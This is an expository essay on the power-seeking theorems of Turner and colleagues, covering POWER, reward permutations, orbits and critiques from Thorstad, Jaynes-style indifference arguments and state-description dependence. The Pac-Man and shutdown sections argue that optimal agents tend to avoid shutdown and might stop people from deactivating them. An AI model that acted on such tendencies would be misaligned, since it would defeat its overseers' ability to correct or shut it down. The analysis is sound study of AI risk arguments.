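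For example, suppose two identical taxis each choose between a group going home and a group going to work. The payoff is 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both must use the same strategy, the best one is to flip a coin, which gives 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because its partner's coin makes both choices equally good. They could get 2 by changing together, so that one always takes the home group and the other always takes the work group. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games, such joint changes can improve a locally optimal shared strategy exactly when at least one player randomises.

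The theorem helps predict the behaviour of agents that run the same program, but it doesn't guarantee that separately trained teams are compatible. In the lever game, a team whose two players always pull lever 3 satisfies it, and so does a team whose players always pull lever 5, but if a player from one team is paired with a player from the other, they get nothing.

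## How do the power-seeking theorems use permutations of states?

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* permute rewards, whereas other-play permutes the labels of a game and leaves the game unchanged. Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify a dispute about whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that they would, because power helps with most goals. Others, including Yann LeCun, thought that this attributes human instincts to machines. The paper turns the suggestion into a mathematical claim by treating a highly intelligent agent as an optimal policy and power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and by counting permuted reward functions to make "tend to" precise.

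### An environment with eight states

The theorems concern a rewardless MDP, which has finitely many states and actions but no specified reward function or discount rate. Any reward function added to it depends only on the agent's current state. The paper's main example has eight states. From the start S, the agent can go left to L0, right to R0, or directly to a terminal state T, which it can never leave.

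| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| S | L0, R0, T |
| L0 | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| R0 | R1, R2 |
| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |
| T | T |

The only difference between the two sides is that the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2, where its only move is back to L1.

### Visit distributions

A visit distribution records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in $s$, it is the vector

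$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ has a 1 for that state and a 0 for every other state. At a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there spends 10 units of discounted time in L1. If it alternates between L1 and L2, it spends 5.26 units in L1 and 4.74 in L2. The total is always $1/(1-\gamma)$.

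A policy's visit distribution is the time it spends in each state, and its value is that time multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states. The environment determines which visit distributions are available from a state, and the reward function determines which of those is best. From S, four of the available distributions come from going left first, six from going right first, and one from going to T.

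Some items are never the only best choice. For example, an agent that alternates between R1 and R2 could always do at least as well by staying in whichever of the two gives more reward. Turner and colleagues call such items dominated and can ignore them in their proofs. Alternating between L1 and L2 isn't dominated, because it is the best way to collect a large reward in L2.

### Optimality probability and POWER

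Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over reward functions, such as an observer's beliefs about the agent's goal. The optimality probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) = \Pr_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\pi^*(s) = a \text{ for some optimal policy } \pi^*\big).$$

If two actions tie, both count as optimal. The theorems also cover an observer who knows the reward function. This observer's distribution puts all its weight on that function, so the optimality probability is 0 or 1.

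The paper measures power by how well an agent can do on average across many goals. Its measure, written POWER, is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for being in $s$ at the start, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as the discount rate approaches 1.

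Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The POWER of T is 1/2, the average of one such number, because the agent has no choice there. The POWER of R1 is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can settle in R1 or R2. The POWER of L1 is between these, at 0.59 for a discount rate of 0.9, because the agent can be in L2 only every other step.

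An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states lead to each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. A step that the agent can immediately undo therefore barely changes its POWER when the agent is patient, meaning $\gamma$ is close to 1.

POWER can overstate what an agent is able to do in practice. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. The paper therefore also defines a version of POWER based on the policies the agent knows how to find. In one example, an agent can reach two terminal states from a state on the left and three from a state on the right, but two of those three require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With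 random rewards as before and a discount rate close to 1, the state on the right has more POWER for an optimal agent (3/4 against 2/3), but the state on the left has more for an agent that hasn't found the hidden actions (2/3 against 1/2).

Both measures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution contains only reward functions that reward T, T has the most POWER and going there is optimal. Claiming that agents tend to go right therefore requires comparing many distributions.

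### Fitting one set of options inside another

Let $\phi$ be the permutation that swaps L0 with R0, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2, and leaves S and T in place. Applying $\phi$ to the four visit distributions that begin by going left gives four of the six that begin by going right. The options on the right therefore contain a copy of the options on the left. In general, one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if a permutation that only swaps pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first.

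This $\phi$ is not a symmetry of the environment, because it exchanges R2, where the agent can stay, with L2, where it can't. Relabelling the actions can't make it a symmetry, since L2 has one possible next state and R2 has two. Apart from the identity, the only permutation of states that preserves the transitions in this environment swaps R1 with R2, and we can't use it to compare going left with going right.

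The copy of the left side's options only has to fit inside the right side's, so the right can have extra moves. Those extra moves give the right its advantage. If $\phi$ were a symmetry of the environment, it would match the two sides exactly, and neither direction would be favoured.

### Counting within an orbit

Like a single reward function, a distribution over reward functions has an orbit. With eight states, there are 40,320 ways to permute the rewards, and the paper uses all of them. Turner and colleagues compare the definition of "most" to a vote among the members of an orbit. A quantity $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make $f_1$ strictly larger as make $f_2$ strictly larger:

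$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \ge \big|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

If the rewards in different states are independent draws from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint reward distribution unchanged. The orbit then contains only that distribution, so a claim about most of the orbit's members becomes an inequality for that one distribution.

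To see why right can't lose to left, take a single reward function $R$, and let $R^\phi$ be the version in which $\phi$ has moved the rewards. Write $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ for the best value the agent can get by going left from S, and $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ for the best it can get by going right. If left is strictly better under $R$, then

$$V_{\text{left}}(R^\phi) \le V_{\text{right}}(R) < V_{\text{left}}(R) \le V_{\text{right}}(R^\phi).$$

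The last inequality holds because every option on the left has a copy on the right, and moving the rewards along with the states gives the copy the same value. The first holds for the same reason, but it also requires that applying $\phi$ twice restores the original rewards, which is why the permutation may only swap pairs of states. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that left is better under $R$, so right is strictly better under $R^\phi$. As with the cupboard and the study, each reward function that favours left is paired with a different one that favours right.

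For example, suppose only L2 gives a reward, of 1 per step. At a discount rate of 0.9, going left is worth about 4.26, because the agent can be in L2 only every other step. After the swap, the reward is in R2, and going right is worth 8.1, because the agent can stay there. If the permutation preserved the dynamics, the two values would have to be equal. A copy guarantees only that the value after the swap is at least as large as the value before it, which is enough for the count.

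We can count a whole orbit by hand if exactly two of the eight states give a reward of 1 and the others give 0. There are 28 such reward functions. At a discount rate of 0.9, the best first moves from S are as follows:

| Best first move | Reward functions | Rewarded states |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | S and any L state; any two L states; R0 with L1 or L2 |
| Right | 10 | S and any R state; any two R states; L0 with R1 or R2; L2 with R1 or R2 |
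| Left or right | 3 | L0 and R0; L1 with R1 or R2 |
| To T | 7 | T and any other state |

The swap pairs the eight reward functions that favour left with eight of the ten that favour right. The other two give rewards at L2 and at either R1 or R2, and they favour right because the agent can collect the reward at every step on the right. If only one state gives a reward, three reward functions favour left and three favour right. The theorem allows such ties and rules out only orbits in which more reward functions favour left than right.

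### States and actions with more options

Proposition 6.6 applies this argument to POWER. If the visit distributions available from $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. If $s$ also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim is false.

In the example, R1 beats L1, and both beat T, but these are separate results for each pair. The reward distributions that rank L1 above T may not be the ones that rank R1 above L1, so it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three states in that order.

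Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in the same state $s$. It assumes that the visit distributions of policies that take $a$ in $s$ contain a copy of those of policies that take $a'$ in $s$. It then has two parts, each with a condition on what the agent can reach:

- If the agent can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions.
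- If the agent can reach the states that come after $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of these two actions in $s$, or an action with the same effect, then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions.

The first condition is needed because an agent that can return to $s$ can choose again, which would give it more options after $a'$ than the comparison includes. The second condition prevents the swap from changing the value of other actions. Here the third action, going to T, keeps its value when we apply $\phi$ because $\phi$ moves neither S nor T. If the third action also led to L1, the swap would change its value too, and it might become better than right.

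If going right also adds an option that is non-dominated from S, the reverse claims again fail. In the example, settling in R2 is such an option.

### Where patient agents end up

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate, but its condition is hard to satisfy because the options have to match step by step. If a corridor of ten states led from S to R0, there would no longer be a copy. After two steps, an agent that went left could already be in L1 or L2, while one that went right would still be in the corridor.

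For an agent that maximises its average reward per step, which corresponds to a discount rate of 1, only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares recurrent state distributions. There are six from S: staying in L1, R1, R2 or T, alternating between L1 and L2, and alternating between R1 and R2. States where the agent can stay forever are called 1-cycles.

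Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these distributions, $D$ and $D'$, available from the same state. Suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$ and the other non-dominated distributions share no states with either set. Then for most reward distributions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in $D$ as in $D'$. In the example, $D$ could be the three distributions on the right and $D'$ the two on the left. Adding a corridor on the right would not change this result.

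Corollary 6.14 requires only that the agent can reach at least two 1-cycles and settle in either. Then, for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of these 1-cycles is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. The proof uses only a swap of the two 1-cycles. The theorem's condition on the other distributions holds automatically, because $D$ and $D'$ together include every distribution available from the starting state. The reverse claim fails if there is a third 1-cycle.

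The paper leaves open whether having a million suitable permutations instead of one would strengthen the tendency. It would in the case of a single terminal state. Suppose the agent can settle in $k$ states, including the terminal one, and all rewards differ. Ending up in the terminal state is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the $k$. Within an orbit, each of these states has the highest reward equally often, so the terminal state is optimal for one in $k$ of the orbit's reward functions.

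### Pac-Man and shutdown

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but leave out its usual scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position on the screen.

Suppose a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left. Going left leads to one final screen, while going right leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes available, so not going left is optimal for most reward functions. Surviving need not be valuable in itself, because many of the other outcomes are also final screens. Under some of these reward functions, the best plan is to stay alive now and die later in a different position.

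The corollary usually constrains only where an agent ends up, not what it does on the way. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to idle forever in one particular spot in a room, but it may pass through that spot. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so not ending up there means never entering it. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can settle in several other places, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. This count treats shutdown as a single state, so it depends on how we model the agent's situation.

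The paper also suggests that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, but the theorem supports this only for environments where the agent has a way to prevent shutdown and the options match as the theorem requires. The paper conjectures that agents with a discount rate close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much this and similar theorems bear on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI.

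### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal policies do not always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well optimal policies do. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the discount rate approaches 1. An agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and going north-east with a probability of 2/3.

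A one-way street with three parking spots gives the same numbers. A car can enter at the first spot or the second, and can then only stay put or drive forwards. Entering at the first spot keeps all three available, so it is the more POWER-seeking choice. But it is the best choice only if the first spot is the best one. Otherwise the driver reaches the best spot sooner by entering at the second.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic used a longer one-way street to question its main claim. A car starts at the first of five places. It can stay at each place or move to the next, and the last place is a dead end that stands for shutdown. The table uses random rewards and a discount rate close to 1, as before.

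| Place | POWER | Probability that moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | – |

Every move forwards reduces the car's POWER, yet moving on is usually optimal at the first three places. Turner replied that the example agrees with the theorems. Optimal policies tend to avoid ending at the last place, since it is the best of the five only one time in five. They still tend to move on because most of the good places are usually further ahead.

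Turner also stated a simpler criterion for patient agents. If two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap, and the first set contains a copy of the second, then the first action tends to be optimal and to seek more POWER. The one-way street doesn't meet this criterion because the sets overlap, since a car that stays where it is can still reach every place it could reach by moving on. Shutdown always meets the no-overlap condition because an agent that has shut down can't reach any other outcome.

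### Which environments qualify?

More broadly, the critic complained that the paper gives no simple description of the environments its main claim covers, and no reason to care about that particular set. Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation, but said they fit most of the structured environments he had tried to reason about. One example was Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed opponent, where a move that loses immediately leaves fewer outcomes available than a move that continues the game.

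They also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. The paper suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. The critic pointed out that swapping "intact" with "broken" in every state turns each reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind is more common. Turner answered that the claim concerns only the next move, and that optimal policies may well break the vase eventually. The two positions are compatible because a robot that does best with a broken vase can often break it later, while one that does best with an intact vase must never break it.

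The critic's objection about randomness is harder to answer. In Pac-Man with ghosts that move at random, a player who dies now can be certain of reaching a particular final screen, but a player who survives for now can't. The certain outcome has no copy among the uncertain ones, so neither Theorem 6.13 nor Corollary 6.14 applies. The paper says that irregular randomness can make the theorem's conditions hard to satisfy.

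This can reverse the conclusion as well as block the proof. Suppose that dying now leads to screen C, while surviving leads to screen A or B with equal probability, whatever the player does. Consider the reward functions that give 0 in one state and 1 everywhere else. If the 0 is at A or B, dying now is better, because it earns an average reward of 1 per step while surviving earns an expected 0.5. Surviving is better only if the 0 is at C. If the 0 is anywhere else, the choice makes no difference in the long run. Dying now is therefore better for twice as many reward functions in this orbit as surviving is. Outcomes count as options in the theorem only if the agent can choose between them.

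Turner and colleagues add that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Most real tasks are only partially observable, and learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, even when they outperform humans. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such cases, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

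## What can still be proved if only dynamics-preserving permutations are allowed?

In the eight-state environment, the permutation that gives going right its advantage doesn't preserve the transitions, because it swaps L2 with R2 and the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. If we count only over permutations that do preserve the transitions, the definition of "most" still makes sense, but each reward function's orbit has fewer members. The consequences for optimal actions given below are derived from published lemmas and are not themselves a published theorem.

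### Exact ties and unanimous orbits

Let $H$ be the group of dynamics-preserving permutations that fix a state $s$, where each $\phi \in H$ comes with a matching $\alpha_s$ of the actions in $s$. By the lemma about moving rewards, an action $a$ is optimal in $s$ under $R$ exactly when $\alpha_s(a)$ is optimal in $s$ under $R^\phi$. Turner and colleagues prove a related lemma for distributions over rewards. Permuting the available visit distributions and the reward distribution in the same way doesn't change optimality probabilities.

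Suppose some member of $H$ turns $a$ into $b$. It maps the orbit of $R$ one-to-one onto itself, and it turns every reward function that makes $a$ optimal into one that makes $b$ optimal. So $b$ is optimal for at least as many members of the orbit as $a$ is. The inverse permutation gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the numbers are equal:

$$\big|\{R' \in H \cdot R : a \text{ is optimal in } s\}\big| = \big|\{R' \in H \cdot R : b \text{ is optimal in } s\}\big|.$$

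The tie also holds if we count over all dynamics-preserving permutations, including those that move $s$.

If the permutations in $H$ can map $a$ to any of $k$ actions, counting $a$ itself, then $a$ is the only optimal action for at most $1/k$ of the members of each orbit. This is because each of the $k$ actions is the only optimal one for the same number of members, and no two of them can be the only optimal one for the same member.

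If no member of $H$ moves $a$, then $a$ is optimal either for every reward function in an orbit of $H$ or for none of them. $H$ imposes no relation between two actions that it never exchanges, so the first can be better than the second for every reward function in one orbit and worse for every reward function in another.

One-member orbits are the easiest way to refute a supposed tendency, because the tendency fails if the single member goes against it. When the group is small, many ordinary reward functions have one-member orbits, and each is a possible counterexample.

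A dynamics-preserving permutation can only send a terminal state to another terminal state, so if shutdown is the only terminal state, every such permutation leaves it in place. The reward function that gives 1 at shutdown and 0 elsewhere is then the only member of its orbit, and an agent with that reward function should shut down if it can. However many other states the agent could reach, this orbit is a counterexample to the claim that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the decided cases in every orbit.

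If a dynamics-preserving permutation swaps two states, the restricted group also gives neither an advantage in POWER, because each has more POWER than the other for equally many distributions in every orbit.

A counting argument requires a finite orbit. For a robot at the centre of a round arena, the rotations form an infinite group, so we have to rely instead on the earlier result about observers with symmetric beliefs. Panangaden and colleagues extend the theory of MDP homomorphisms to such continuous groups.

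### Three rooms and a hall

A robot at a fork can go left into room x, or right into a hall from which it must enter room y or room z. It can't leave any of these three rooms once it enters. The rooms give rewards of 3, 1 and 0 per step in some order. The robot maximises its average reward, so only the room where it ends up matters.

There are six ways to arrange the rewards. Left is best in the two arrangements that put the 3 in room x, and right is best in the other four. If we treat all six as one orbit, right is best in twice as many arrangements as left.

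But the only non-identity permutation that preserves the transitions swaps y with z. Room x is one step from the fork and the other rooms are two steps away, so no symmetry exchanges x with either of them. The six arrangements therefore fall into three orbits.

| Orbit, with rewards listed for x, y and z | Best first move |
|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) | Left in both |
| (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) | Right in both |
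| (0, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 3) | Right in both |

The same action wins throughout each orbit. Left wins for both members of the first orbit, so there is no orbit-level tendency towards right. Right wins in the other two orbits, but to turn that into a forecast we would have to choose how to weight the orbits, and the group doesn't determine the weights.

If the hall is removed, all three rooms open directly off the fork. Every permutation of the rooms then preserves the transitions, and the six arrangements form a single orbit. Each room is best in two of them, so avoiding any given room is best in four. This tendency still holds when only dynamics-preserving permutations are allowed, because each room has two exact counterparts.

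Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make the same count for a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them, and in those two, swapping its utility with either fruit's makes survival best. The count depends only on the list of outcomes, so it is the same with or without a hall. In their example, the ghost is on the left and both fruits are on the right, which resembles the fork with the hall.

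### When rewards along the way matter

With a discount rate below 1, the reward in the hall matters too. Suppose that the rewards in all five places are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and let $M$ be the larger of $r_y$ and $r_z$. After the first step, going left is worth $r_x/(1-\gamma)$ and going right is worth $r_{\text{hall}} + \gamma M/(1-\gamma)$. Left is therefore better when

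$$r_x > (1-\gamma)\, r_{\text{hall}} + \gamma M.$$

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the probability that a uniform $r_x$ exceeds it is 1 minus its value. On average, $r_{\text{hall}}$ is 1/2 and $M$ is 2/3, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{left}) = 1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{2} - \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

A robot that cares only about the next step goes left with probability 1/2. The probability falls to 0.35 at a discount rate of 0.9 and approaches 1/3 as the discount rate approaches 1. This result comes from the assumption about the rewards, not from the symmetry between y and z.

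Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply here at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. A robot that goes left visits two places, the fork and room x, while a robot that goes right visits three. Permuting the places can't turn a visit distribution with two nonzero entries into one with three, so the options on the right contain no copy of the option on the left.

A better proof couldn't fill this gap, because the tendency is false even when we count over all permutations. Suppose the five places carry penalties of 1, a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion per step, in some order. At a discount rate of 0.9, the better route is the one whose largest unavoidable penalty is smaller. Right is better only if the penalty in x exceeds both the penalty in the hall and the smaller of those in y and z. This holds for 50 of the 120 permutations, and left is better in the other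 70. Going right lets the robot choose between two rooms, but it also makes the robot incur the hall's penalty.

Independent rewards from a distribution with a similarly wide spread of penalties would also favour left. So right's advantage under discounting depends on the shape of the uniform distribution as well as on treating every state alike. But with average reward, right is better in 80 of the 120 permutations, because the hall's reward no longer counts.

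### Between true symmetries and arbitrary permutations

A weaker requirement is that a permutation preserve the option set of a state $s$, meaning that it maps the set of visit distributions available from $s$ onto itself. Every dynamics-preserving permutation that leaves $s$ in place does this, but so do some others. Suppose a coin flip sends the robot from its starting point to state a or state b, and that a leads to terminal state c and b to terminal state d. Swapping only c and d does not preserve the dynamics, because a would then lead to d. But it does preserve the option set of the starting state, because the robot's expected time in c equals its expected time in d.

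If we permute the rewards using a dynamics-preserving permutation, the optimal value at the start state stays the same. If the permutation also maps the options available after one action onto those available after another, the two actions are optimal equally often. We can't conclude anything about other states from these permutations. In the example, permuting the rewards changes the value of a if c and d have different rewards.

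For an agent that maximises average reward, a permutation need only preserve the long-run cycles, not the paths to them. More exactly, it must map the set of non-dominated recurrent state distributions onto itself. At the fork with the hall, these distributions correspond to staying in x, in y and in z. Every permutation of the rooms preserves this set, so all six arrangements are in one orbit again, and the tendency to avoid x is restored.

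In the eight-state environment, the original theorems claim that the agent tends to avoid the terminal state T and to go right instead of left, but only the first tendency survives under this looser requirement. The agent can stay forever in T, R1 or R2, and none of these belongs to any other non-dominated cycle, so we can permute them freely. Ending up in T is therefore the only best outcome for at most a third of the reward functions in each orbit. But L1 also belongs to the alternation between L1 and L2, so we can't swap it with any other state. A reward function that rewards only L1 is alone in its orbit and favours going left.

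The theorems use embeddings, which place a copy of one option set inside another and so prove an inequality rather than the tie that a symmetry would prove.

Embeddings don't form a group, so they have no orbits of their own, and we have to choose a larger set of permutations to count over. In the eight-state environment, we can swap L0 with R0 and then swap either L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, or L1 with R2 and L2 with R1. Both permutations embed the left-hand options in the right-hand ones. Performing one after the other swaps L1 with L2 and R1 with R2, which would turn staying in L1 into staying in L2, and the agent can't do that. The identity doesn't embed the left-hand options in the right-hand ones either.

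Turner and colleagues use all the permutations, but their counting argument requires only that the embedding map the set of reward functions being counted onto itself. The smallest such set is the pair $R$ and $R^\phi$, and right does at least as well as left in every such pair. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem also requires only particular permutations. Someone who objects to weighting all 40,320 permutations equally therefore still has to say whether the two members of each pair deserve similar weight.

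The table lists the classes roughly from strictest to loosest, but they are not perfectly nested, because swapping x with y at the fork preserves the long-run cycles but does not embed any discounted options.

| Permutations allowed | Do they form a group? | What they prove | Fork with the hall, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that preserve the transitions | Yes | Exchanged actions are optimal equally often, at every discount rate | No tendency |
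| Those that preserve the option set at the start | Yes | Ties between exchanged actions at the start | No tendency |
| Those that preserve the long-run cycles | Yes | Exchanged outcomes are best equally often for average reward | Room x is the only best outcome in at most a third of each orbit |
| Those that embed one option set in another | No | The larger set does at least as well as the smaller | Right does at least as well as left |
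| All permutations | Yes | Nothing alone, but they give the embeddings a set to count over | Right wins four of the six arrangements |

### Which permutations express ignorance?

Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking where their conditions hold. To get from the count to this expectation, we need the principle of indifference, which says that we should give alternatives equal probability if we know of no reason to favour any of them.

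The standard warning about this rule is a problem posed by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1889. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If one end is fixed and the chord's angle is uniform, the answer is 1/3. If the chord's midpoint is uniform over the circle's area, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint of a longer chord must lie within half a radius of the centre.

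Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argues that we should be indifferent between problems and not between events. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we must assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so a definite answer can't depend on any of them. Independence from orientation means that the density of the chord's midpoint depends only on its distance $r$ from the centre. Independence from size then restricts the density to

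$$f(r) = \frac{q\, r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q},$$

where $R$ is the radius and $q$ is a positive constant. The probability of a long chord is then $2^{-q}$. This rules out uniform angles. Independence from position requires $q = 1$, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague threw broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predicted distribution of lengths.

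By this standard, dynamics-preserving permutations are the best candidates for expressing ignorance about an agent's goal. For an observer who knows only the layout of the fork and the hall, swapping the rewards of y and z just relabels the problem, but swapping those of x and y changes it, because only one of those rooms lies beyond the hall. Even a symmetry of the dynamics doesn't justify treating two rooms alike if the observer knows more than the layout. If y contains a charger and z is an empty cupboard, the observer has a reason to treat them differently, even though swapping them preserves the dynamics.

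More permutations are legitimate if the layout played no part in choosing the goal. Suppose someone writes the three rewards on cards, shuffles them and hangs one on each door without looking. All six arrangements are then equally likely, and the probability that left is best is exactly 1/3. In a similar case that Jaynes discusses, nobody specifies the order of a deck of cards before shuffling, so the probabilities of poker hands must be unchanged under all $52!$ permutations of the deck.

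An observer who cares only about average reward might also use permutations that preserve the long-run cycles, since the goals they exchange offer the agent the same long-run choices. This makes the goals equally probable only if the journey to each room did not influence which goal the agent received, which is a claim about where the goal came from.

### How much can indifference establish?

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that symmetry doesn't settle even Bertrand's problem. Jaynes imagines long straws that fall without regard to the circle, so one straw can cross two neighbouring circles. The mathematical form of independence from position depends on this picture, and it changes if we imagine choosing the chord another way. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same rotations, changes of scale and shifts, and describes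 an experiment that supports an answer other than Jaynes's.

A list of the permutations of a reward function can't replace an account of how the agent gets its goal. Assigning three rewards to three rooms by shuffling cards onto the doors makes all six arrangements equally likely, but designing a robot for a purpose does not, even if the rooms and rewards are the same.

Jaynes concedes that some problems have too many invariances for any answer to satisfy them all. For example, suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. This conflict can't arise with permutations of finitely many states, because averaging any beliefs over the permutations gives beliefs that satisfy all the invariances. However, the invariances don't determine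 how much probability each orbit gets. If the only allowed permutation swaps y and z, an observer can satisfy the required invariance and still assign left any probability from 0 to 1.

A defender of the power-seeking theorems can reply that the theorems don't rely on indifference, because they apply to the orbit of whatever beliefs an observer has about the agent's goal.

A result about most members of an orbit need not hold for the observer's own beliefs, which are only one member. Suppose an observer gives room x a 90% probability of having the highest reward, and y and z 5% each. The observer should expect a robot that maximises average reward to go left. Permuting the rooms gives two other sets of beliefs, one with 90% on y and one with 90% on z, and both favour right. Two of the orbit's three members therefore favour right, but the observer should still predict left. Treating the observer's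 beliefs as a random draw from the orbit would require applying the principle of indifference again, this time to beliefs instead of rewards. This problem doesn't arise if the permutations leave the observer's beliefs unchanged, because the orbit then has only one member.

The count does show how strongly beliefs must favour particular goals to overturn the tendency. At the fork, we can turn each arrangement that favours left into two that favour right by swapping the reward in x with the one in y or z. Left is therefore likelier than right only if the arrangements that favour it are, on average, more than twice as probable as their permuted versions. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if $n$ permutations turn every parameter setting that favours one set of outcomes into settings that favour another, without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many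 settings favour the second set. With a thousand rooms off the hall, goals that favour x would have to be, on average, over a thousand times as probable as their permuted versions for left to be likelier.

Jaynes makes a comparable point about straws thrown onto a circle. Not knowing which outcome to prefer doesn't make the outcomes equally frequent, and a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords. But an ordinary thrower lacks the skill to consistently produce anything other than the symmetric distribution, so that distribution is a good prediction. Jaynes adds that the problem statement should include any circumstance likely to influence the result.

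The intentions of an agent's designers are such a circumstance. Someone who builds a robot to wait in room x is trying to pick out one goal among many, so a thousandfold preference for that goal is not surprising. Thorstad objects on these grounds to what he calls designer neutrality, the practice of proving results with few assumptions about designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, not what would happen if they used no judgment. Thorstad also cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that such weak assumptions support convergence only on a few aims: keeping options open, preserving present goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

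Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one in the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that anyone who relies on this claim has to argue for it.

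## Do the conclusions depend on how the states are described?

To count permuted goals, we need a list of states, and the same environment can be described with a longer or shorter list. We can use MDP homomorphisms to test whether the choice of list matters. A prediction about behaviour shouldn't change when we merge states that a homomorphism treats as equivalent, or split one state into several equivalent ones. A prediction for one known reward function passes this test because merging preserves optimal values, but a count over an orbit can fail it.

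### A room with a dial

In the earlier fork example, a robot can go left into room x or right into a hall that leads to rooms y and z, and only the room it ends up in matters. Suppose there is now a dial with $k$ positions beside the door to room x. The robot sets the dial as it enters and can't change it later. This splits x into $k$ terminal states, one for each position, and gives the robot $k$ ways of going left.

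If the dial makes no difference to the reward, a homomorphism merges the $k$ copies of x and the $k$ ways of going left, which gives back the original fork. Left is then best in a third of the arrangements of three different rewards, as before. But if each position can have its own reward, there are $k+2$ terminal states, and left is best whenever the highest reward is at one of the $k$ copies. This is true for

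$$\frac{k}{k+2}$$

of the arrangements. With eight positions, the share is 0.8. The tendency to go right has become a stronger tendency to go left, and the only change to the building is a dial.

The count changes even for a reward function that ignores the dial. Without the dial, the six arrangements of the rewards 3, 1 and 0 form one orbit if we allow all permutations. With an eight-position dial, they belong to three orbits of 90 members each, depending on which reward is in room x.

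| Reward in room x at the start, whatever the dial shows | Left better | Right better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| 1 | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| 0 | 72 | 18 | 0 |

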